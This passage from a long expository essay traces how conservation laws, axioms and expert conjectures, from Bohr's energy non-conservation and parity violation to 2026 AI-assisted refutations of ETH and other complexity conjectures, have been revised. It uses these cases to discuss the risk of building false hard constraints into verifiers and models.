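In 1923 the American physicist Arthur Compton reported that X rays have a longer wavelength after they bounce off electrons. Einstein's idea of light quanta, or particles of light, explained this easily. A quantum hits an electron like one billiard ball hitting another and gives up some of its energy. But Niels Bohr rejected light quanta, since light also behaves as a wave. He preferred to give up the exact conservation of energy and momentum. *The First Phase of the Bohr-Einstein Dialogue* (Klein, 1970) argues that Bohr took this radical step for a conservative reason, to save the wave theory.

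Bohr published the proposal in 1924 with Hendrik Kramers and John Slater. In their theory, an atom could absorb energy without any other atom having given it up, and energy was conserved only on average over many events. Slater said later that Bohr and Kramers had added this against his better judgment. As in the choices Quine described, physicists had to give something up, and they disagreed about what would be the smallest loss. Arnold Sommerfeld had called giving up exact conservation the mildest sacrifice available to the wave theory, whereas Einstein thought that the conservation laws held strictly.

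Conservation on average is a much weaker rule than it sounds. Suppose each event creates or destroys one unit of energy at random. After a million events, the average error per event is only about a thousandth of a unit, but the total is typically off by a thousand units. Erwin Schrödinger, who liked the theory, showed that the energy of an isolated system would drift without limit in this way, though usually too slowly to notice. Einstein objected that a mirrored box full of radiation would jitter more and more violently.

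Two experiments settled the question in 1925. If light quanta exist, an electron recoils at the moment an X ray scatters off it, but in Bohr's theory the two events were independent. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger used one counter to detect the electrons and another to detect the X rays. The counters fired together orders of magnitude more often than chance would allow. Compton and Alfred Simon photographed the tracks in a cloud chamber and found that the angles of the electron and the X ray matched as conservation required. Energy and momentum were conserved in individual collisions, and Bohr accepted the result.

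### The missing energy in beta decay

Bohr soon had another reason to doubt energy conservation. In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron and turns into a different nucleus. If nothing else comes out, conservation of energy and momentum requires every electron from a given kind of nucleus to have the same energy. But experiments showed electrons with a range of energies.

In 1927, Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested whether the electrons all started with equal energy and some lost energy on the way out. They did this by measuring heat, as Franklin recounts in *The Prehistory of the Neutrino*. They used radium E, a form of bismuth that emits electrons with up to 1,050,000 electronvolts of energy. If the slower electrons had lost energy inside the sample, that energy would have warmed it, and the total heat would have been at least a million electronvolts per decay. They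 measured 344,000, give or take 40,000, which is close to the average energy of the electrons that came out. Lise Meitner, who had long defended the idea that the electrons started out equal, repeated the experiment with better apparatus and got 337,000.

So about two thirds of the energy was missing. Bohr suggested again that energy balanced only on average. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed what he called a "desperate way out", in which an unseen particle leaves with the electron and carries the rest of the energy. The debate went on for years, according to IN2P3, France's institute for nuclear and particle physics. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the particle, now called the neutrino.

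Pauli had kept the law of conservation of energy by proposing an undetected particle, much as astronomers had kept Newton's law by proposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Like them, he specified what he was adding. His particle had no charge, a definite spin and at most a hundredth of a proton's mass, so other physicists could look for it.

The law of energy conservation was true throughout, and Pauli was right to trust both it and the measurements. But the constraint "the energies of the electron and the nucleus add up to the energy released" was false. A program that enforced this constraint on the radium E data would have changed every electron's energy to about 1,050,000 electronvolts, nearly three times the true average, and erased the evidence for the neutrino.

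Another apparent violation came in 1936, when Robert Shankland ran an experiment like Compton's and got results that, as Peierls (1936) wrote in *Interpretation of Shankland's Experiment*, contradicted the conservation of energy and momentum in individual collisions. The Spectator (1936) reported that one or two of the greatest living physicists thought Shankland was probably right. English, Danish and German teams then repeated the measurement, and none could confirm his results.

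### Parity

A process conserves parity if its mirror image is also a process that could happen in nature. Eugene Wigner formulated the law of parity conservation in the early 1930s, according to a University of Oregon page, and it became part of quantum mechanics. As Forman (1982) explains in *Parity*, physicists regarded the difference between left and right as a human convention, like the choice of which way is up on a map. Nobody had found an experiment that could tell left from right.

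By 1956, physicists were puzzled by two particles, theta and tau, that had almost identical masses and lifetimes but decayed into products with opposite parity. If parity was conserved, they had to be different particles. Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, considered the possibility that they were one particle and that parity was not conserved.

Lee and Yang reviewed the evidence for parity conservation separately for each force. The evidence was excellent for electromagnetism and the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but there was none for the weak force, which causes beta decay. They called parity conservation in weak interactions "only an extrapolated hypothesis unsupported by experimental evidence".

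Physicists had studied beta decay for half a century, but the quantities they had measured, such as the electrons' energies and the angles between particles' paths, are the same in a mirror. To tell left from right, they needed to compare a direction of spin with a direction of travel. An upright mirror beside a spinning top reverses the spin but not up and down. Nobody had made such a comparison, so none of the earlier beta decay experiments counted toward the n in the rule of three.

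Within a year of Lee and Yang proposing the experiment, Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues carried it out (Bietenholz, 2024). They lined up radioactive cobalt nuclei so that, seen from above, all of them spun anticlockwise. More electrons came out downwards than upwards. In a mirror beside the sample, the nuclei would appear to spin clockwise while most electrons still went down, and no real cobalt nuclei behave like that.

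Pauli was as sure of parity conservation as he was of energy conservation. APS's *October 1956* (2022) quotes his remark that he did not believe God was "a weak left-hander". Two days later, the first data from Wu's experiment suggested that he was wrong. One of the two laws was false, and the strength of his belief was a poor guide to which one. The experimental record was a better guide, because physicists had tested energy conservation directly in single collisions but had never tested parity conservation in weak interactions.

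Lee and Yang's paper allows a small check of this idea, because they also asked which other laws had support in weak interactions. There was support for conservation of energy, momentum, electric charge and the number of heavy particles, but not for conservation of angular momentum, parity, time reversal (the rule that a process could also run backwards) or charge conjugation (the rule that swapping particles for antiparticles makes no difference). Seventy years later, all four tested laws have survived in weak interactions, and all the untested ones except angular momentum have failed. The split is striking, though eight laws are a small sample.

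### CP, lepton flavours, mass and baryon number

After parity conservation failed, many physicists adopted the idea that a process and its mirror image might match if every particle were also swapped for its antiparticle. They called this combined symmetry CP. It held until 1964, when an experiment showed that the long-lived neutral kaon sometimes decays into two pions, which CP conservation would forbid. *Tests of Conservation Laws* (Pich and Ramsey-Musolf, 2024) describes many larger violations that physicists have since found in other particles.

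CP violation was hard to detect. About 1 in 500 long-lived kaons (0.197%) decay into two charged pions, according to the Particle Data Group's current tables in Takahashi's *Tests of Discrete Space-Time Symmetries* (2026). Someone who watched 300 decays would have had a 55% chance of seeing none of this kind.

One wider symmetry remains, CPT, which adds time reversal to CP. It provably holds in any quantum field theory that meets certain conditions, including that the theory obeys relativity and that distant events don't influence each other instantly. If CPT holds, the kaon and its antiparticle have exactly the same mass. According to Takahashi, any difference is below 6 parts in 10¹⁹. But the proof applies only if its conditions hold, as was true of the ban on fivefold symmetry.

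Other laws started as patterns in data. Electrons, muons and taus each have their own kind of neutrino, and physicists once thought that the number of each family, or flavour, was conserved separately. Around 2000, experiments established that neutrinos change flavour as they travel, so the law is false for them. But nobody has seen muons or taus break it. If a muon ever decays into just an electron and a photon, it does so less than once in 6 trillion decays.

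The conservation of mass failed less drastically. Chemists had relied on it since the eighteenth century when Einstein's relativity showed that mass is a form of energy. Burning 12 grams of carbon releases about 394 kilojoules. Dividing that energy by the square of the speed of light gives the lost mass, about 4 billionths of a gram, or one part in ten billion of the carbon dioxide produced. No chemist's balance could detect so small a loss. When an electron meets its antiparticle, however, all of their mass can turn into light.

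The conservation of baryon number, which counts protons, neutrons and their heavier relatives and subtracts their antiparticles, has no known exception. If it holds exactly, a free proton can never decay, because no lighter baryon exists. Physicists test this by watching many protons at once, and about 30,000 tonnes of water contain 10³⁴ of them. If a perfect detector saw none of these decay in a year, the rule of three would put the average lifetime above about 3 × 10³³ years. The actual limit is now 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and a pion, but only 9 × 10²⁹ years for decay into anything at all, because a decay is easier to detect when physicists know what to look for. Many theorists still expect the law to fail eventually, partly because exact conservation would make it hard to explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter.

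### Energy in an expanding universe

Energy conservation has a limit. By Noether's theorem, it depends on the laws and the background being the same at all times, but in an expanding universe the distances between galaxies keep growing. When those distances double, the wavelength of each photon crossing the universe also doubles, and its energy halves. The oldest light we can see set out when distances were about 1,100 times shorter, so each of its photons has lost more than 99.9% of its energy.

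In general relativity, nobody has found a generally valid way to say how much gravitational energy a given region contains, so there is no agreed total to show whether the energy that seems to disappear as the universe expands went somewhere else. Some physicists conclude that the universe doesn't conserve energy, while others prefer to assign the missing amount to gravity. They agree about the equations. They also agree that the ordinary law holds in any region small enough, over a short enough time, for the expansion not to matter, so an engineer modelling a power station can rely on it.

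| Law | Basis | Revised? | Scope condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | The laws of motion are the same at all times | Upheld after doubts in 1924, around 1930 and in 1936; total not straightforwardly defined in cosmology | No exchange with the surroundings; expansion of space negligible |
| Momentum | The laws of motion are the same everywhere | No, with a similar caveat in cosmology | No outside force, and every body and field included |
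| Electric charge | A symmetry of electromagnetism | No; electron lifetime above 6.6 × 10²⁸ years | No charge enters or leaves |
| Mass, summed over the parts | Weighing | Yes, absorbed into energy | Energy released is tiny compared with mc² |
| Parity | Assumed mirror symmetry | Yes, 1957 | No weak interactions |
| CP | Assumed after parity failed | Yes, 1964 | No weak interactions |
| CPT | A theorem about quantum field theories | No | Relativity and the theorem's other conditions hold |
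| Separate lepton flavours | Observation | Yes, around 2000 | No neutrinos changing flavour |
| Baryon number | Observation | No; proton lifetime above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for one decay | None known |

Four of these nine laws have failed as originally stated, though the list favours laws with interesting histories, so this proportion isn't a general failure rate. The failures do show that "conservation law" is too broad a category to treat as inviolable. Baryon number conservation has never been observed to fail, but its basis is more like that of an empirical regularity than that of energy conservation.

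The exceptions also don't affect most applications. None of the failures in the table would be measurable in falling pillows, water pipes or chemical reactions. An engineer who builds a conservation law into a model of such things faces a much greater risk from the entries in the last column than from those in the third.

### When action and reaction are unequal

Newton's third law, for example, can appear to fail in a laboratory experiment. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues studied dusty plasma, a gas of charged particles with specks of dust floating in it. Their dust was plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which hovered above a metal electrode in argon.

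The spheres are negatively charged and mostly repel each other. But positive ions stream down past them towards the electrode, and each sphere focuses the stream into a patch of positive charge just below it. This patch can attract a lower sphere, while the lower sphere still repels the upper one. Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* compares the spheres to boats that push each other around with their wakes.

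Momentum is still conserved, because the ions carry off the difference. The spheres alone are an open system, one that exchanges momentum and energy with its surroundings. The forces between them are effective forces, the ones left when we omit the ions from the description, and these need not obey Newton's third law. A network that had to conserve the spheres' own energy would also go wrong, because the ions supply energy too.

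Yu and colleagues trained a neural network on the paths of the spheres and chose which physical rules to build into it. They kept Newton's second law, so the network's forces had to account for each sphere's horizontal acceleration. They assumed that the spheres interact in pairs, that drag from the gas is proportional to speed, and that the force between two spheres depends on their horizontal separation, not on where in the horizontal plane they are. They did not require the two forces in a pair to be equal and opposite. They also allowed height to make a difference, because the ions flow downwards.

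In five experiments with 9 to 18 spheres, the network accounted for more than 99% of the variation in acceleration on held-out data. This only shows that the total force is correct, since errors in two of the forces could cancel. Yu and colleagues therefore worked out each sphere's mass twice, once from its drag and once from its interactions, and the two results agreed well.

For two nearly identical spheres at different heights, the network found that the force on one was about twice the force on the other when they were close together. If the researchers had imposed the third law, the network could at best have reported forces of 2 and 1 as 1.5 each, much as the projection layer reported equal flows in a leaking pipe. For spheres at the same height, where the forces should be equal in theory, the network found them equal without the constraint. It therefore learned the third law where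 the law holds, but it had plenty of data, and a network with less might have needed the constraint.

The results also contradicted two common assumptions about dusty plasma. In the simplest theory, a sphere's charge is proportional to its radius, and therefore to the cube root of its mass. Yu and colleagues found that the charge grew as the mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, and that the power rose with the gas pressure. In the simplest theory, a sphere with eight times the mass has twice the charge, but at a power of 0.80 it has more than five times the charge. Theorists had also assumed that the distance over which the force fades depends only on the plasma, but it varied with the size of the spheres by almost a factor of three.

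An error in the method could have produced these discrepancies. To test for one, Yu and colleagues simulated spheres that obeyed both of the old assumptions and ran the same analysis on them. The analysis recovered the masses and charges well, which suggests that the departure from the cube-root rule is real. The result for the fading distance needs more care, because it comes from fitting a formula that leaves out the ion wakes, and Yu and colleagues warn against reading it too literally.

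They could make these discoveries only because they had not built the assumptions into the network. The rules they did build in were tested less. If drag were not quite proportional to speed, for example, the network would have had to fit the data some other way. Choosing which rules to build in also took most of the effort. Emory University reports that the group met weekly for more than a year to work out the structure of the network, which turned out to be fairly simple.

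## Have logic and mathematics ever been revised?

Mathematicians have given up axioms, withdrawn published theorems and refuted conjectures that most of them believed. Lindley reserved probabilities of zero and one for logic, so anyone who follows him has to know which statements count as logic. People use the words "logic" and "mathematics" for at least five different things.

Rules of inference, axioms, theorems, derived results and conjectures can look alike in a textbook or a program. A rule of inference permits a step in an argument, such as inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". An axiom is a starting point that mathematicians accept without proof, and a theorem is a statement they have proved from axioms. A derived result is the conclusion of a calculation in an applied field, which people often repeat without the conditions it depends on. A conjecture is a statement that nobody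 has proved, however many experts believe it.

### Rules of inference

In 1908 the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected the law of excluded middle, "p or not p", for statements about infinite collections. A proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational illustrates his objection. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 to the power 2, which is 2, so this is an example instead. The proof relies on √2 to the power √2 being either rational or irrational, but doesn't show which.

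Brouwer's followers, the intuitionists, accept "p or q" only from someone who can prove p or prove q, so they reject this proof. They can reach the same conclusion another way, since √2 to the power log₂ 9 is 3. They don't think the excluded middle is false. If "p or not p" were false, p could not be true, because that would make "p or not p" true. But then "not p" would be true, which would also make "p or not p" true, a contradiction. Intuitionists accept this argument, so they agree that nobody will find a counterexample.

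Intuitionistic logic therefore proves less than classical logic but doesn't contradict it, though Brouwer's theory of the real numbers adds principles that do contradict it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1933 that if classical arithmetic contains a contradiction, so does intuitionistic arithmetic, so an engineer who uses the excluded middle to check arithmetic runs no extra risk of contradiction.

In response to quantum physics, Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic in 1936 that drops the distributive law, by which "p and (q or r)" implies "(p and q) or (p and r)". Their reason can be illustrated with the spin of an electron, which is either up or down when measured along any axis. Let p be "up along the horizontal axis", q "up along the vertical axis" and r "down along the vertical axis". In their logic "q or r" is true of every electron, so "p and (q or r)" is true of any electron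 for which p is true. But no quantum state has a definite spin along both axes, so "p and q" and "p and r" are both false.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1968 that physicists had in effect discovered that the distributive law is false, much as they had discovered that physical space is not Euclidean. He expected the new logic to resolve the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, but it didn't, and he later gave up the proposal. One difficulty is that "q or r" can be true in this logic when neither q nor r is, so its "or" may not be the ordinary one. Physicists also still use the distributive law in the mathematics of quantum theory, and their laboratory records are consistent with it, because every spin they measure is either up or down.

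Logicians have built rivals to several classical rules, then, but working mathematicians and physicists have not stopped using any of them.

### Axioms

Axioms have a worse record. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published a system meant to derive arithmetic from pure logic. His Basic Law V makes two classes identical exactly when they have the same members, and in his system it guarantees a class for every condition anyone can state. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a problem. Take the condition "is not a member of itself", and let R be the class of everything that meets it. For any x,

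x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x

Now put R in place of x:

R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R

If R is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is.

In classical logic, a single contradiction implies every statement. The statement p implies "p or q" for any q, and "p or q" together with "not p" implies q. A program that checked proofs against Frege's axioms could therefore have certified that 1 = 2. The program would have seemed sound until someone found the contradiction, nine years after the axiom that caused it was published.

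Frege had written in 1893 that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over this law. He quickly published a repair, but logicians later showed that it leads to another contradiction if there are at least two objects. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo proposed a weaker axiom, which lets mathematicians pick out members only from a set they already have. If they start with a set A and collect the members that don't belong to themselves, Russell's argument proves only that the new set is not in A.

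No theorem of ordinary arithmetic had to change. Frege's law was far more general than the sums it was supposed to support, but people had much better evidence for the sums.

Euclid's parallel postulate is a different case, because nobody found a contradiction in it. The postulate is equivalent to saying that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove it from Euclid's other axioms. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai each worked out a geometry in which many parallels pass through such a point, and in 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that their geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. Euclid's theorems still followed from his axioms, but they were now understood to apply only to spaces that satisfy those axioms.

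One of those theorems is that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. On the Earth's surface, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around it from each other, has three right angles, or 270 degrees. The excess over 180 degrees depends on the triangle's area. With sides of 100 kilometres it is about 0.006 degrees, which surveyors can measure. A program that requires exactly 180 degrees will work for floor plans but reject a correct national survey.

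### Published theorems and what Lean checks

Some published proofs are wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. The theorem was still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in 1991 that was false. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013.

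Peer review still misses such errors. A recent journal article claims to settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, which is whether every question whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) object that the article makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog that called for the article's withdrawal, points out that one of Williams's algorithms already runs faster than the article claims any algorithm can. Checking the claim against known algorithms would have caught this error before publication.

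A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians have used proof assistants on proofs too long for referees to check, including Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres. *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied* treats that case as the start of their acceptance in mainstream mathematics. The proof assistant Lean helped Peter Scholze verify a complicated proof of his own (Quanta Magazine, *The Joy of Why*, 2022).

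Lean nearly eliminates invalid steps, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers stop at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The rule that (a − b) + b = a is then false, since (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3, not 2. The leaking pipe example had the same encoding problem.

A Lean proof can also depend on an unproved premise, which then appears in the formal statement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that the company Logical Intelligence formalized the argument in Lean within a week. The Lean proof showed that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. Lean had not checked that theorem,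 but anyone reading the formal statement could see that the result depended on it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, only some with Lean proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, notes that one, a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, had to be retracted because of a sign error. He also describes a proof that Lean had accepted but hardly anyone yet understood.

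### An amplitude that was supposed to vanish

Physicists use a quantity called the scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a particular way. Gluons, which carry the strong force, have plus or minus helicity, depending on how they spin relative to their direction of travel. According to a standard textbook argument, if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus, the amplitude is zero "at tree level", meaning in the simplest set of diagrams.

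*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument that these amplitudes vanish and shows where it fails. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarization vector, which the calculation must multiply by another vector. Physicists can choose a reference direction that makes all the polarization vectors perpendicular to each other, so the product of any two is zero. A nonzero result therefore requires multiplying each polarization vector by a momentum, but the diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude vanishes.

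But this choice involves dividing by a quantity that depends on how the minus gluon is aligned with each of the others. For most momenta that quantity isn't zero, and the argument is valid. In an alignment called the half-collinear regime it is zero, so the argument fails, and Guevara and colleagues show that the amplitude can be nonzero there.

The exception requires either complex numbers for the momenta or Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. It does not arise for real momenta in ordinary spacetime. Physicists already knew of one example, the three-gluon amplitude, which is nonzero in this alignment.

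Guevara and colleagues worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the six-gluon expression has 32 terms. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), a version of the model then reasoned for about 12 hours and proved the formula. In the region the formula covers, the amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0 once some standard factors are removed. The physicists checked the result by hand against a standard recursion. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the argument to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity.

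A program that required every such amplitude to be zero would have rejected the model's formula. Adding the words "for generic momenta" to the constraint would have prevented this, and the derivation already included that condition.

### Conjectures that experts believed

In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to set n true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition can be met in at most three ways, such as "a is true or b is false or c is true". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that exponential growth is unavoidable. Their conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is that for some fixed ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(εn) steps.

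AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero and so eventually falls below any ε. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 0.66 for 2^100 variables and still 0.13 for 2^10,000. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reports that algorithms of this type gain nothing below about 2^6000 variables. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms.

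Several other conjectures were settled in the same year:

| Conjecture | Claim | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n | False (May) |
| Jacobian | A polynomial map that is invertible near every point, in a certain strict sense, has a polynomial inverse | False in three dimensions (July) |
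| 3SUM | Finding three of n numbers that add up to zero takes about n² steps | False: n^1.9992 is enough (October) |
| All-pairs shortest paths | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³ steps | False: n^2.9995 is enough (October) |
| Unique Games | Certain systems of equations are hard to solve even approximately | True (October) |
| Matrix exponent | Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes little more than n² steps | False: the exponent is 9/4 (November) |

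Only one of these six conjectures turned out to be true, but we can't use the table to estimate how often conjectures fail. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and the model solved roughly 10%, so most are still open. False conjectures may also be quicker to settle, because a single fast algorithm refutes a claim that none exists, while proving the claim requires ruling out every possible algorithm.

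Some experts had been less confident than others. In the Geomblog's *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016), a computer scientist responds to criticism of results that depend on SETH, a stronger version of ETH. His best guess was that SETH was true, and most people he had asked agreed, but he called this "far from a universal opinion". Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Opinion on matrix multiplication was more one-sided. IFLScience's *Chasing perfection in a long standing theoretical computing riddle* says that most experts expected an exponent of 2, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) traces opinions on the matter to "a sense of how the world should be".

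The expectation had an obvious basis, since the product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries and every method must write them down. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and since 1969 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI lowered it to 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can do better. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the new minimum as half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the product. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Aaronson was surprised that anyone could prove an exponent above 2.

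In both cases the Lean proof differs slightly from the paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the running-time bound verified in Lean for ETH is a little weaker than the published one, but it still refutes the conjecture. For matrices, the Lean proof covers only methods that don't use division. This matters little for the real numbers, because Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that division can't lower the exponent for them. But in each case somebody had to compare the statement proved in Lean with the one in the paper. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, cited in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), says people must do this themselves.

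### What a verifier would have rejected

Suppose that in September 2026 engineers had built a program to check computer science research, with ETH as a hard constraint. It would have rejected both companies' 3-SAT algorithms, even though Lean had checked them. If the engineers had also fixed the matrix exponent at 2, the program would have accepted OpenAI's October algorithm, because a method that takes n^(9/4) steps doesn't exclude a faster one. But it would have rejected the November proof that no faster one exists.

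A false constraint in a filter blocks some true results. Using ETH as an axiom would have been worse, because a false axiom can let a prover derive every false statement. The program could have combined ETH with the new algorithm to derive a contradiction, and from that, as with Frege's law, anything else.

Computer scientists had mostly avoided this by stating the assumption with the result. *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)*, a paper co-written by the person who wrote the Geomblog reply, includes the assumption in its title. (Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one string of letters into another.) The title is still true now that SETH has been disproved, but it no longer gives a reason to think the problem is hard. According to the Boston Globe's headline about the same work, computer scientists had looked for 40 years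 for a solution that "doesn't exist". An engineer who copied a constraint from that headline would not have known that it depended on SETH.

Much of the work that relied on ETH also still holds in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues count "hundreds if not thousands" of results that used it to show that some problem needs a certain amount of time. They recommend going back to a 1990 conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms don't contradict. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip through all n points of a flat network takes about 2^√n steps. Under the older conjecture, the √n becomes n^0.499, or n to any other power below one half. The change is this small because the reductions, the proofs that translate one problem into another, never depended on ETH.

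Reductions even helped refute the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) explain in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that researchers had translated both problems into a problem about triangles in networks to show that the triangle problem was hard. Anthropic's model Claude then found a fast algorithm for a version of the triangle problem, and the same translations turned it into fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) soon found a fast 3SUM algorithm using a different method, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*.

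A flag based on the old conjectures would still be useful in practice. Ignoring constants, n^1.9992 falls to half of n² only when n reaches 2^1250. If an AI system claims to solve every 3-SAT problem with a thousand variables in a few seconds, its developers should suspect a mistake.

### Does some logic have to stay fixed?

Quine's web of belief leaves even logic open to revision, but in 1970 he argued that people who deny a law of logic only change the subject. Suppose a woman says it is raining and not raining, and insists she means it literally. Her listeners would conclude that she uses "not" in an unusual way, since the word's ordinary meaning depends on laws like the one she denies. Similarly, an intuitionist who rejects "p or not p" may just mean something stricter by "or".

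Even if Quine was right about that, people still have to choose which "or" to use, and one may serve a given purpose better than another. His argument explains why denials of logic sound strange, but it doesn't show that the familiar laws will always be the best to reason with.

Putnam, who had once wanted to revise logic to fit physics, looked for a principle that nobody could give up. In 1978 he proposed the minimal principle of contradiction, that not every statement is both true and false. Someone who accepted every statement along with its negation could not reason or expect anything in particular. Even Graham Priest, the best-known defender of the view that some contradictions are true, agrees that not all of them are. The principle is about as safe as a hard constraint can be, but it rules out very little. A system that answers yes to every question would violate it, but a system could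 still contradict itself repeatedly about a single topic.

Saul Kripke raised a different difficulty in lectures in the 1970s, which Romina Padró developed in her 2015 dissertation as the "adoption problem". Imagine a man who has never inferred a particular case from a general statement. He accepts that all ravens are black and that the bird in front of him is a raven, but doesn't conclude that it is black. A friend tells him the rule that whatever is true of all things of a kind is true of each one, and he accepts this too. But the rule is itself a general statement, so to apply it to ravens he would have to infer a particular case from it. He can't do that, and if he could, he wouldn't need the rule.

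The argument suggests that nobody can acquire the most basic rules of inference just by accepting a statement of them. It doesn't show that those rules are correct, and it doesn't cover the law of excluded middle, which people can adopt or drop without this difficulty. Programmers can also avoid the difficulty by writing a rule directly into a proof checker's code instead of adding it to the statements the program accepts. The code must contain some rules, or the program could not check anything, but programmers can replace those rules in the next version.

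Philosophers who call themselves anti-exceptionalists think people should choose a logic in roughly the way scientists choose a theory, by comparing how well each candidate fits the evidence, how simple it is and how much it explains. They disagree about which logic is best. Timothy Williamson favours classical logic, partly because mathematicians have used it so successfully and would lose a great deal without it. Priest thinks that paradoxes such as the liar ("this sentence is false") count in favour of a logic that tolerates some contradictions.

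Ole Hjortland, who shares their method, doubts that the success of mathematics supports classical logic as broadly as Williamson believes. Mathematicians' success is evidence that the excluded middle holds for numbers, sets and functions, but it is little evidence about vague words or sentences about their own truth, because mathematicians don't apply the law to those. A critic of classical logic can keep all of mathematics by adding the excluded middle as a premise about mathematical objects, which restricts the law to those objects instead of treating it as a general law of logic.

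## When do vague words, self-reference or conflicting premises defeat strict consistency?

A strict consistency constraint requires every statement to be either true or false and never both. Vague words and sentences about their own truth, the subjects of Hjortland's doubts about classical logic, can make this impossible, as can premises that contradict each other. A model may then fail the constraint without having made a mistake, although a narrower constraint usually still works.

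### The heap

The heap paradox, or sorites, goes back to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. A pile of 10,000 grains of wheat is a heap. Taking away one grain can't stop it being a heap, so 9,999 grains are a heap too, and so are 9,998. After 10,000 steps, it follows that zero grains are a heap. The argument also works in reverse: zero grains are not a heap, and adding one grain never creates a heap, so 10,000 grains are not a heap either.

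Engineers might build the one-grain rule into a model that scores piles from 0 ("clearly not a heap") to 1 ("clearly a heap"). If h(n) is the score for a pile of n grains, the rule is h(n) = h(n − 1). The engineers also set h(0) = 0 and h(10,000) = 1. No model can satisfy all three conditions. If the engineers keep only the rule, the model has to give every pile the same score, like the network that output 7 for every image of a walking man.

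If neighbouring scores may differ by at most 0.0001, the score must use the whole allowance at every step to fall by 1 over 10,000 steps. The only solution is h(n) = n/10,000, which gives a pile of 5,000 grains a score of 0.5, although it is obviously a heap. A soft constraint that penalizes the squared difference between neighbours pulls the scores towards the same straight line. With an allowance of 0.01, the score could fall from 1 to 0 within 100 grains, but the rule would not determine which 100.

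Small allowances add up in reasoning too. In 1966 the philosopher Ernest Adams showed that in any valid argument

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

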